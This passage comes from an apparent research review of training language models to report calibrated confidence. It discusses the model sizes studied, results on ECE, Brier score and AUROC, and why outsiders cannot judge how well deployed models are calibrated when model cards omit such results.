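Most of the experiments use models with 9 billion parameters or fewer. Exceptions include Lin and colleagues' early work on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and LACIE's tests on Llama-3-70B. There is little evidence on reinforcement learning on stated confidence for models above 8 or 9 billion parameters. Bani-Harouni and colleagues expect their method to work on larger models but did not have the compute to test it.

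When Finlay and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model, their method again had the lowest ECE on mathematics. Its Brier score and AUROC were competitive but not the best, a weaker result than with the smaller model. This result and Xi and colleagues' inconclusive run with a 14-billion-parameter model don't show whether model size makes calibration training easier or harder.

There is even less public evidence on deployed models. The reports and model cards that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed lack calibration results, so outsiders can't learn from them how well calibrated the models are, though the developers may have trained for calibration anyway. Outsiders can run most of these checks, because a test of stated confidence needs only the model's text and a set of graded answers. But they can't compare the model with its earlier versions unless the developer provides access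 to those versions, so they may be unable to tell whether training improved or damaged its calibration.
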